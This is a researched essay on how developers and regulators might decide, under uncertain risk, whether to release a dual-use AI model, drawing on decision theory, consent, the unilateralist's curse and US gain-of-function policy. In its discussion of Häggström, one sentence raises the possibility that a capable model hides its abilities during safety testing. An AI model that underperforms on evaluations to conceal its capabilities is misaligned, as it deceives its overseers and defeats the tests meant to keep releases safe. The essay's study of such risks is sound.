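Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are still unreliable. Their highest estimate is almost 1,000 times their lowest, largely because nobody knows how deadly such a virus would be in people. They call the calculation illustrative and list reasons why it might be too high, such as better containment than in ordinary laboratories, or too low, such as weaker standards in other countries. The calculation also covers only accidents. They wanted experts to estimate the risk of deliberate misuse as well, but there are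 even fewer records of that.

### The release case across a range of estimates

Suppose the developer's advisers agree only that the chance of an attack under open release is between 0.1% and 10%, and that vetted access makes it ten times smaller. The next table gives the expected net number of lives saved.

| Chance of an attack under open release | Open release | Vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
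| 0.1% | 390 | 319 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 350 | 315 | 0 |
| 1% | 300 | 310 | 0 |
| 4% | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| 10% | –600 | 220 | 0 |

Open release is best only if the chance is below about 0.9%, so vetted access is better in most of the range. Wrongly choosing open release can also do more harm than wrongly choosing vetted access. Vetted access saves 71 fewer lives than open release would if the chance is really 0.1%, while open release leads to an outcome 820 lives worse than vetted access if the chance is really 10%.

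The developer could still maximise expected value by using a best guess for the chance of an attack. That guess has to be the average of the possible figures, weighted by how credible each is, because each policy's value changes in proportion to that chance. A developer might think that 0.1% is by far the most likely figure and still have an average above 0.9%. If the only candidates are 0.1% and 10%, open release is better only when the developer thinks the higher figure has less than an 8% chance of being right. If the developer gives it a 10% chance, the average is 1.09%, and vetted access is better.

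The effect of vetting is uncertain too. If vetting only halved the chance of an attack, open release would be the best option as long as its own chance of an attack was no higher than 1.6%. If that chance were 10%, vetted access would be worth –180, and the developer should not release the model at all. The case for vetted access therefore depends on evidence that the checks work, as well as on doubts about open release.

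### Rules that do not need a best guess

A developer who thinks that any best guess would be arbitrary can use a different kind of rule, such as minimax regret. For each possible chance of an attack, the developer works out how far each option would fall short of the best option for that chance. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

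| | Regret if the chance is 0.1% | Regret if the chance is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 820 | 820 |
| Vetted access | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| No release | 390 | 220 | 390 |

Minimax regret easily favours vetted access. However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer also has a larger model that would avert 1,200 deaths if released openly but would let an attacker kill 30,000 people. Releasing it would save a net 1,170 lives in expectation if the chance of an attack is 0.1%, and lose a net 1,800 if the chance is 10%. The largest regret of vetted access rises to 851, because it saves far fewer lives than the larger model in the favourable case. The largest regret of openly releasing the original model is still 820, so minimax regret now favours releasing it openly. It is hard to see why having a more dangerous model available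 should be a reason for less caution with the original one.

Maximin is a more pessimistic rule, which requires choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the attack happens, open release results in a net loss of 9,600 lives, and vetted access results in a net loss of 9,680 because it averts fewer deaths. Withholding the model results in a net loss of zero at worst, so maximin favours it. Because maximin doesn't take account of probability, it also ranks vetted access below open release, even though vetting makes the attack ten times less likely.

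The two rules disagree here mainly because they use different inputs. If the developer applies maximin to the expected values in the range, the worst figures are –600 for open release, 220 for vetted access and zero for no release, so the rule selects vetted access. If the developer applies minimax regret to actual outcomes, the rule selects no release, which has a largest regret of 400, against more than 9,000 for either of the others. The choice depends most on whether the developer trusts the experts enough to treat 10% as an upper limit.

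Maximin is best known from John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls argued that people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it would make its worst position as good as possible. He relied heavily on the assumption that they would have no idea of the probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi assumed instead that people who knew a fifth of the population would be migrant workers would see a 20% chance of becoming one. On his account, they would choose the society with the highest expected value. Hansson doubts that either thought experiment helps with real risks, where people are ignorant in a quite different way. The developer, for example, knows that vetting lowers the risk, and it would be odd to use a rule that ignores that.

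Maximin also depends on which disasters the developer thinks of. Withholding the model has a worst outcome of zero only because the release case includes no catastrophe that the model could prevent. If the model might help stop an epidemic that would otherwise kill 20,000 people, the worst outcome could come from withholding it.

A less extreme approach, called Robust Decision Making, is to test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. It is used in planning for climate change and disasters, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that its suitability for the most advanced AI is largely untested. In the release case it would favour vetted access, which saves at least 220 lives anywhere in the range and at most 71 fewer than the best option.

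### The precautionary principle

In law, the precautionary principle applies when there are reasonable scientific grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but not enough evidence to prove it. Authorities may then, and often should, act against the possible danger without waiting for proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this meaning to two texts of 1992, the United Nations' Rio Declaration and the European Union's treaty. It is narrower than the common reading of the principle as a general instruction to be careful.

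The legal principle is therefore about evidence, and it matters little in the original release case, where everyone accepts the figure of 1%. It matters more when experts dispute whether the figure is 0.1% or 10%, because a regulator could then restrict open release before the dispute is settled. Many philosophers have proposed broader principles, closer to a general rule of caution. Someone who accepts one of these might oppose open release even at a known 1%, on the grounds that the worst outcome is so bad.

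Scientists can reasonably complain that neither version gives them much guidance. The legal principle does not specify how strong the suspicion must be or what action would be appropriate. A broad rule of caution can support opposite decisions about the flu experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby fear that the experiments will start a pandemic, which is a reason to stop them. Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years and hopes that the experiments will help to predict and prevent the next one, so caution may also be a reason to continue.

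One reply is that a principle can be useful without deciding every case. The legal version at least rules out the common argument that scientists may go ahead because nobody has proved their work dangerous. For example, a virologist could not dismiss all concern about the ferret virus by saying that no one has shown it spreads between people, since only an outbreak would prove that conclusively.

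Another reply is that opposite fears often stop conflicting once there are more than two options. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the money for these flu experiments could instead pay for safer research, surveillance or better vaccines. The proper comparison is therefore between a whole programme of work that includes the experiments and one that spends the same money on other things. If the second programme protects people from natural pandemics almost as well, both fears are reasons to choose it.

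Delaying open release can also be a form of precaution. Suppose the developer thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right probability, and could learn which is right from six months of vetted access. If it is 0.1%, the developer switches to open release for the rest of the year and saves about 355 lives over the full year. If it is 10%, the developer keeps vetting users and saves 220. The average is about 287, compared with 270 for a full year of vetted access and a net loss of 105 for immediate open release. A developer that started with open release couldn't switch to vetted access after learning that the risk was high, because it couldn't withdraw the copies already released.

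Other industries also learn from use. Before car airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in many kinds of crash with dummies of different sizes, including infant and pregnant dummies. The airbags still caused many injuries, most of them minor, and engineers made them safer by studying real accidents. Learning from use works when manufacturers can change the next car and one failure doesn't kill thousands of people.

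### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't establish whether the chance of an attack is above or below 0.9%, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. The developer could release the model openly if critics had to prove that the chance was higher, but would have to choose vetted access if it had to prove that the chance was lower.

Scientists normally put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists. This makes them less likely to accept an effect that isn't real (a false positive) but more likely to miss one that is (a false negative). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine to show why practical decisions can need a different balance. Delaying a flight when the engine is sound is better than taking off when it is defective. Scientists can therefore leave the defect out of their textbooks until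 it is proven and still advise the airline not to fly. The encyclopedia argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the same standard of evidence were always right for both scientific knowledge and practical decisions.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) thinks developers of advanced AI should convincingly show that the risk of human extinction is small before they deploy a model. He compares the decision to one made during the Manhattan Project, when physicists considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work on the question "highly desirable", even though the project had already gone ahead with the test.

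Häggström argues that companies cannot meet this burden with their current tests. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. Testers would have to trust the model to trust the results, which is circular. This is a strong objection to relying on a model's behaviour alone, but it is less persuasive against tests the model cannot influence, such as testing whether the company's checks stop people with false identities.

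Statistical proof is even less feasible. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 340 comparable open releases without an attack to be 95% confident that the chance of an attack was below 0.9% per release. A regulator who demanded this would forbid every new kind of release, including safe ones that would save lives. The developer might instead have to show which steps an attacker would need to take, which of them the model makes easier and what would still stop the attacker. The required strength of this argument could then depend on the harm at stake, as it does with the aircraft engine.

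### Fixed limits and repeated releases

Some people set a maximum acceptable risk to try to avoid comparing the options each time. Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but would hardly object to a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of one in 10³⁰, so the limit must be somewhere between the two.

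The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called this limit, when the risk is human extinction caused by AI, a person's "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to destroy humanity, and that the hope that AI will save people from them is worth the risk. If survival were all that mattered, AI would have to reduce the probability of extinction from those other dangers by more than two percentage points for a 2% risk to be worth taking. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

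Expected value reasoning suggests a limit far below 2%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not think it settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Including future generations makes the problem worse. With an estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people, the same chance amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, and still larger estimates might make people hesitate to take even everyday risks such as crossing the street.

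The effect of a 2% limit also depends on what it covers. Aaronson applied it to the continued development of AI as a whole. If companies applied it to each release instead, the risks would accumulate. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe over 35 releases would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

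The calculation assumes that each release adds a separate risk. Suppose instead that the 2% were the chance that all the models shared one fatal flaw, which would show itself at the first release. Surviving that release would then mean the later ones were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2% however many followed. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since new models share methods with old ones but are also more capable. A regulator could allow for this by limiting the total risk of the whole series and counting each release's risk toward that limit.

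Established industries have numerical limits on risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between such limits, operators commonly have to make it as low as is reasonably practicable.

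These limits give conflicting results in the release case. If a regulator applied the nuclear figures to each person's risk, open release would easily pass, because its risk of one in 80 million is far below the limit of one in a million. If the regulator treated each hour that the model is available as a flight-hour, open release, with a 1% chance of an attack in a year, would be over 1,000 times the aviation limit, and vetted access would be over 100 times the limit. That comparison may be too strict, since a model with 100 million users is more like a whole fleet than a single aircraft.

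### What AI developers use as limits

Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a weapon. This is easier to test than the chance of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to attack, what other help they have and how well the safeguards work. A model could therefore have the same test results in two settings but create a 0.1% chance of an attack in one and a 10% chance in the other.

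At some companies, crossing a threshold means stopping development or not releasing the model, while at others it means adding specified protections. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should also include a safety margin to cover errors in testing, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave this margin out.

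Engineers have long used such margins, commonly building bridges to carry two or three times the greatest expected load. Food regulators have traditionally set the permitted dose of a substance at a hundredth of the highest dose that had no observable effect on animals. If the developer's estimate could be ten times too low, a comparable margin would allow open release only when the estimated chance of an attack was below about 0.09%. But if an estimate of, say, 0.2% is correct, this margin leads the developer to choose vetted access, which saves 62 fewer lives than open release.

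Developers usually judge each kind of risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to combine them. A model might fall just below the limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation, yet be too dangerous overall. Adding up the risks is difficult because they can interact and because some, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability and an amount of harm. Under one traditional rule, a company may accept a new risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, but the people who gain from that reduction may not be those who face the new risk.

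Ziosi and colleagues also see no easy substitute. They consider cost–benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These can make the reasoning easier to check, but they cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and they may create false confidence. The review presents these as open problems and deliberately recommends no solutions. AI differs in this from aviation, where a regulator, not each manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophic failure is acceptable.

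### When the right moral criterion is also uncertain

Even a developer who knew every probability might not know which moral criterion to apply, a kind of doubt philosophers call moral uncertainty. In the original release case, maximising expected value favours vetted access, ex ante contractualism favours open release, and strict individualist weighing favours no release.

One popular proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A decision-maker gives each moral theory a probability of being right and scores each option's "choiceworthiness" by how strongly the theory supports it. The decision-maker then multiplies each score by the theory's probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total, its expected choiceworthiness. Van de Poel regards this as the best-developed approach but thinks it is wrong for decisions about acceptable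 risk.

His first objection is that the theories have no common scale. Suppose the developer has 60% confidence in maximising expected value and 40% in strict individualist weighing. Expected value gives vetted access a score of 310 and no release a score of zero. Individualist weighing forbids vetted access, but neither theory gives a number for how bad it would be to ignore the prohibition. If ignoring it were as bad as losing 100 lives, vetted access would score 0.6 × 310 − 0.4 × 100 = 146 and beat no release. If it were as bad as losing 1,000 lives, vetted access would score −214 and no release would win.

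Van de Poel puts more weight on a second objection, which is that people exposed to a risk are owed moral reasons, not just the result of a calculation. He imagines a government that orders a full lockdown during a pandemic and explains only that this option had the highest expected choiceworthiness. Citizens could check the arithmetic without learning why the lockdown was justified. Defenders of the method can answer that people also accept election results on procedural grounds. Van de Poel replies that elections have a democratic authority that one decision-maker's private confidence in moral theories lacks.

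This objection seems a little too strong. A developer could say that vetted access saves nearly as many lives as any other option on most estimates and greatly reduces the danger to people who gain nothing. Those are moral reasons, and a calculation might have helped the developer see their importance. Van de Poel accepts that decision-makers may balance reasons against each other. He objects that once they also multiply by their confidence in each theory, nobody can tell how much each reason counted.

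A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right, but this can mean ignoring a large chance of doing something terrible. Suppose a decision-maker has 51% confidence in a theory that slightly favours one option and 49% confidence in a theory under which that option is terrible. Under this rule, they would choose it anyway. The result can also depend on how people count theories. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism 20% and divides the other 80% equally among ten theories under which its recommendation is wrong. They would follow utilitarianism because the others get only 8% each, even though they think it is probably wrong.

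Van de Poel tries out several rules on the lockdown example, using invented scores for a utilitarian theory, a theory of social justice and a libertarian one. The theories and the confidence in them stay the same throughout:

| Rule | Recommended policy |
|---|---|
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | Full lockdown |
| Expected choiceworthiness using only each theory's ranking | Partial lockdown |
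| The favourite theory | Full lockdown |
| The option that wins or ties when compared with each other option | Partial lockdown |
| The option most likely to be permissible | No lockdown or full lockdown |
| Maximin across the theories | No lockdown |

Every policy is the best choice under at least one decision rule, so a decision-maker who is unsure which moral theory is right may also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty.

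Van de Poel proposes instead to consider moral uncertainty from the beginning, not after each theory has ranked the options. He sees moral theories as at least partly complementary, because each can identify reasons that matter. The decision-maker would consider these reasons together and revise principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Uncertainty can also create new reasons, such as to look for better options or to prefer reversible decisions. The preference for reversible decisions would favour vetted access, since the developer can later switch to open release but cannot undo an open release.

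He suggests using Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which decision-makers imagine looking back from each possible future and ask whether they could still defend what they did. After an attack under open release, the developer would have to explain why it hadn't checked its users. If it released nothing for a year, it would have to explain itself to the families of patients the model could have saved. If an attack happened under vetted access, the developer could at least say that it had made the attack much less likely while keeping most of the benefit.

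Van de Poel thinks decision-makers should try to avoid any future that is unacceptable under a credible moral theory. In the release case this may rule out every option, because both kinds of release are unacceptable under strict individualist weighing, and withholding the model is unacceptable under a theory that gives priority to saving lives. He accepts that decision-makers may then have to look for the least unacceptable result. To find it, they would need to judge how serious each theory's objection is, which is much the same comparison he thought the theories could not support.

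## Consent and the authority to decide

Even if everyone agreed that vetted access was the best policy in the release case because it saves a net 310 lives, that would not by itself entitle the developer to adopt it without asking anyone. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a patient still may not operate on him against his will. In medicine, being right about the balance of risks and benefits does not give a person the authority to act on it.

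### Why medical consent does not carry over

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the ethos of medicine shifted in the 20th century from trusting doctors' decisions to aiming to put patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in medical research. Medicine can give each person a veto because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent other patients from having theirs.

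Asveld (2006) explains in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that some people have proposed the same principle for technology. Häggström sees its appeal, since the taxi driver who wanted to jump the opening bridge at least asked his passengers, while the head of an AI company has asked hardly any of the 8 billion people a release might endanger. But Häggström also reports a dilemma that Hansson raised. Large projects become impossible if everyone affected has a veto, but without that veto the procedure isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

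Giving everyone a veto would stop good projects almost as reliably as bad ones. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a policy, whether for a good reason, by mistake or out of spite, the chance that none of 8 billion people would object would be about one in 3,000. The veto would also favour not going ahead, because the patients whom the model would save could not veto a decision to withhold it.

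Hansson has other reasons for keeping informed consent out of such decisions. Nobody can say precisely who a large engineering project will affect, whereas a surgeon knows whose consent she needs. Consent also comes too late, because people can only accept or refuse a plan that others have already made. A yes-or-no public vote on open release, for example, would leave out the option of vetted access. Hansson wants the public to take part earlier, while the alternatives are still being worked out. He thinks informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. An AI developer could, for example, ask users to accept the risk of bad medical advice from its model.

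### Hypothetical consent

Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that he would agree if he could. A developer might try to justify a release in the same way, by asking what the people at risk would accept.

The answer depends on what these imagined people know. If they didn't know whether the model would serve them, open release would lower each person's chance of dying by 300 in 8 billion and vetted access would lower it by 310 in 8 billion, so they would choose vetted access. If they knew who would be served, 7.9 billion of them would have no reason to accept either. Harsanyi's thought experiment about choosing a society gives the first answer, and strict individualist weighing gives the second. Deciding how much the imagined people know already amounts to choosing between these criteria, so their consent adds no new argument.

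The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, a court could not fairly make them sell it for that price on Wednesday. Doctors have to guess what an unconscious patient wants because they cannot ask him, but the developer could ask at least some of the people it puts at risk, which makes guessing harder to excuse.

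Merely staying in place does not count as consent either. David Hume compared a poor peasant who remains in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The people in the release case have even less choice, since nobody can move out of range of an attack that may happen anywhere.

### Votes and representatives

Häggström gives up on individual consent but still thinks AI companies need democratically legitimate collective consent. He would want elections in which AI risk was the central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition was met. His argument doesn't depend entirely on the risk of catastrophe, because he expects advanced AI to transform work and every other part of society even if it is safe.

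A vote is not consent either, since the losing side bears the risk anyway. It does give people an equal say and, in a working democracy, a chance to remove those who decided badly. This is a good basis for authority over the people who can vote, but the risk may extend well beyond them. If the 100 million people whom the model serves all lived in one country of 150 million, they could approve open release by two to one, but about 9,800 of the 10,000 people killed in an attack would be foreigners who had no vote.

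A worldwide vote would have a different fault, because it would count every voter equally regardless of how much they have at stake. The 7.9 billion people with nothing to gain from open release could easily outvote the 100 million who do and block it, even though it would have saved about 400 people. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2026) criticizes bioethicists for paying little attention to such research and even less to its global side, so there is little work on how to include people in other countries.

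Unlike voters in a mass vote, representatives have time to study the evidence and can ask for an option that the developer did not offer, such as a weaker model. American biology already uses community representatives on a small scale. Institutions that receive federal money for research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. Local representation makes sense for a leak, which would endanger the neighbours first, but the people endangered by a published result or a released model need not live nearby.

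It also matters who chooses the representatives and whether they can refuse. A company that picks its own advisers can pick people who agree with it, and a company that can ignore its advisers still decides alone how safe other people will be. Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint about domination would apply to that company as much as to one with no advisers. A panel that can block or change a release, and whose members are chosen by someone other than the developer, seems the best of these substitutes, though no existing body could choose one on behalf of everyone at risk.

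### Exposed, beneficiary, decision-maker

Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) offers a way to find out who needs this kind of protection. The analyst first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. One person can have several of these roles. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, before examining how risks and benefits are distributed, whose rights are affected and who has power over whom. Hansson intends this method to supplement the usual analysis of probabilities and severities.

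| In the release case | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the model serves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone else | Yes | No | No |
| A profit-making developer | Yes, as much as anyone | Yes | Yes |

In practice, the developer decides and benefits while others are exposed, although its own staff also face some risk. Suppose open release earns $100 million, which 1,000 owners and employees share equally. Each receives $100,000 and takes on a one-in-80-million risk of death, which is worth 12.5 cents at a price of $10 per one-in-a-million risk. Such a small risk gives them almost no reason to be careful, whereas a driver has a strong reason because she could be hurt in her own crash.

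Moving the decision to a government regulator removes the profit motive but may introduce the opposite bias, toward withholding models. The public would blame an official for an attack that used a model she had approved, but hardly anyone would trace a patient's death to her decision to withhold one.

### Well-meaning groups that decide separately

Even developers with no interest in profit would release too much if each of them decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several groups can take a step that affects everyone.

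Suppose ten groups have equivalent models and open release would do more harm than good. Each group wants what is best for everyone, but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases. In general, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each group's chance of error and *N* is the number of groups.

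The unilateralist's curse can arise even if none of the groups is biased. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group's estimate equals the true value of the step plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The average estimate may be excellent, but the most optimistic group is the one that acts. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner has usually paid too much, at least in the estimation of all the other bidders, as Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

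One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, is harder to judge. Its staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism in the late 1970s. Four governments are thought to have known it and kept it secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

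The 65% figure is probably too high for AI companies, because they read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If all ten made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10%. But more groups acquire a given ability as it gets cheaper, and with 30 independent groups, the chance would be about 96%.

### Remedies, and objections to deference

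Groups can begin by sharing their evidence and arguments, which may settle the disagreement. But they do not always know who else faces the same decision, and in dual-use research the evidence itself may be dangerous to share.

A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone, by asking how good the release is likely to be if every other group has considered it and decided against it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate of the release's value is above zero. If 1 is the typical size of an error, that threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four. In the example with ten groups, each would have to be cautious enough to cut its chance of error from 10% to about 1% to bring the combined chance down to 10%. Groups that are this cautious will also hold back some models that they should have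 released.

Finally, groups can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action. More realistically, groups could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. In the example, a majority vote would go wrong only if six or more of the ten groups were wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.015% if their errors are independent.

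In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

It is unclear who should vote. If only groups able to release a model take part, the vote excludes those who never built one because they thought it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the moral case for including everyone affected and the case for excluding a group that intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws do not fully solve the problem either, because the country with the most favourable view of the technology will allow it.

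One objection to deferring to the majority is that progress has often depended on people who ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general.

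Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that an imagined vote might turn out differently if it included the public. They add that the curse could be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm, because other pressures, such as deference to the Church, may once have made people too timid. They suspect that these pressures have weakened in modern science, which rewards being first. The same seems true of AI companies. Ellsberg's case also differs from a release in that the colleagues who would have outvoted him worked for the government whose failures the papers exposed, so they were poor judges of whether the public should know.

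*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse affects only agents who act on their first estimate, not all agents. Bostrom and colleagues would agree, since their second remedy relies on this, but they doubt that real people can do the necessary calculation. A company that expects a rival to release first also has a commercial reason not to attempt it.

The curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a step. If ten reviewers each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good release, they would block it 65% of the time. Giving every exposed person a veto is the extreme case. Adding reviewers therefore makes a decision safer only if one mistaken reviewer cannot settle it.

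### Dividing the work between scientists and assessors

Some scientists have wanted to leave questions of misuse entirely to others. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, said that the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Douglas thinks the most promising defence of this attitude is a division of moral labour, but that it excuses scientists from very little. He also distinguishes the attitude from the claim that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own work. Even if that claim is right, a scientist who is free to publish a dangerous result still has to decide whether to publish it.

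In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Ori Lev and Arnon Keren argue that scientists should share responsibility with outside assessors. They reject the other extreme, that scientists alone are responsible because they best understand how others could misuse their work. Scientists could try to meet such a responsibility by following the precautionary principle, but it gives them little guidance. If they weighed risks against benefits instead, their biases and limited knowledge would make them likely to do it badly.

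The release case shows why one group rarely has all the necessary knowledge. The developer knows what the model can do, while a security service may know how many people are planning an attack and what they lack. An estimate such as 1% requires both, and the developer also has a stake in the answer.

When scientists and committees divide the work of managing risk, each may rely too much on the other. A scientist may publish because a committee approved the project, while the committee approved it because the scientist reported nothing alarming. Scientists must therefore remain responsible for noticing and disclosing what their work makes possible, even if others decide what to do about it.

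*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) examines whether scientists who do such research are acting unethically, a neglected question despite broad agreement that everyone involved has duties. Scientists often have no training in biosecurity and cannot get the information needed to assess a risk. Specialist ethics committees could help, but few exist. The article concludes that dual-use research may be unethical as long as nothing is in place to limit its bad effects, even if no particular experiment is objectionable in itself. This conclusion puts a heavy burden on scientists, who cannot create a national review system by themselves, and is more convincing as a criticism of the governments and funders who could.

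### Oversight of dangerous biology in the United States

The American government tried to fill part of this gap in July 2026 with a policy on high-risk life sciences research. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called it the first explicit federal prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research (quoted in Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*). Such research gives a pathogen new properties, for example by making it spread more easily.

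*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy's contents. The government will no longer fund seven categories of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, and "mirror life", meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. An independent board replaces the funding agencies in reviewing other work that might qualify as dangerous. Researchers and universities must identify risky projects and assess their risks and benefits before applying for funding. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for five years.

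A flat ban differs from the policy the government adopted after the H5N1 studies, when it was willing to fund such work if no other feasible method could answer the question. A ban leaves scientists less room to judge in their own favour, but it also stops experiments whose benefits would outweigh their risks. Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

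Critics have concentrated on the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, whose estimates of deaths from laboratory accidents helped make the case against the flu experiments. He thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Its effect will depend largely on how agencies interpret it, and they were given 120 days, until late November, to issue detailed guidance.

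The NIH is also replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a single biosafety policy for all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research and a stronger role for the institutional committees. The public could comment until October 19.

Both policies work mainly through federal funding. The government would need a new law from Congress to control research it doesn't fund, and it has said it wants one. This limit would matter even more for AI, because a developer with private investors has no research grant to lose.

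### Making risk-takers pay or insure

A government can also leave the decision with those who create a risk but make them pay for it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed this for dangerous biological research in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017). The government either commissions experts to estimate the risk and sets a price based on their estimate, or requires the laboratory to buy liability insurance, in which case insurers make the estimate. The price becomes part of the project's budget, so a funding body can compare the full cost with the scientific value, much as it does for any other project, without working out how many lives the research will save.

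The price still depends on whose estimate of the risk is right. If each expected death costs $10 million, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, about 2,000 expected deaths, would add about $20 billion to the yearly cost of one laboratory. Fouchier's estimate would add less than $500,000. An insurer would have some reason to estimate the risk more accurately than either side, because it would lose money if it set the premium too low and lose customers if it set the premium too high. But it would have to rely on the same sparse accident records.

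In the release case, the charge would be $1 billion for open release and $100 million for vetted access. A developer that expected to earn $500 million from open release and $300 million from vetted access would choose to vet its users. If it expected to earn only $50 million from vetted access, it would release nothing, even though vetted access would save a net 310 lives. When deciding whether a project is worth its cost, a public funder counts the benefits to patients, but a company counts only what its customers pay. A charge for the harm may therefore have to come with a payment for the benefits the company can't sell.

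Insurance is harder to arrange for rare catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. An insurer would need $100 billion to cover the attack in full. If it could pay at most $10 billion, a premium based on the 1% risk would be about $100 million, and the developer would have no financial reason to care about the other nine-tenths of the expected harm. The government could collect the difference as a levy. American law instead requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and limits their total liability, which leaves part of the risk with the public.

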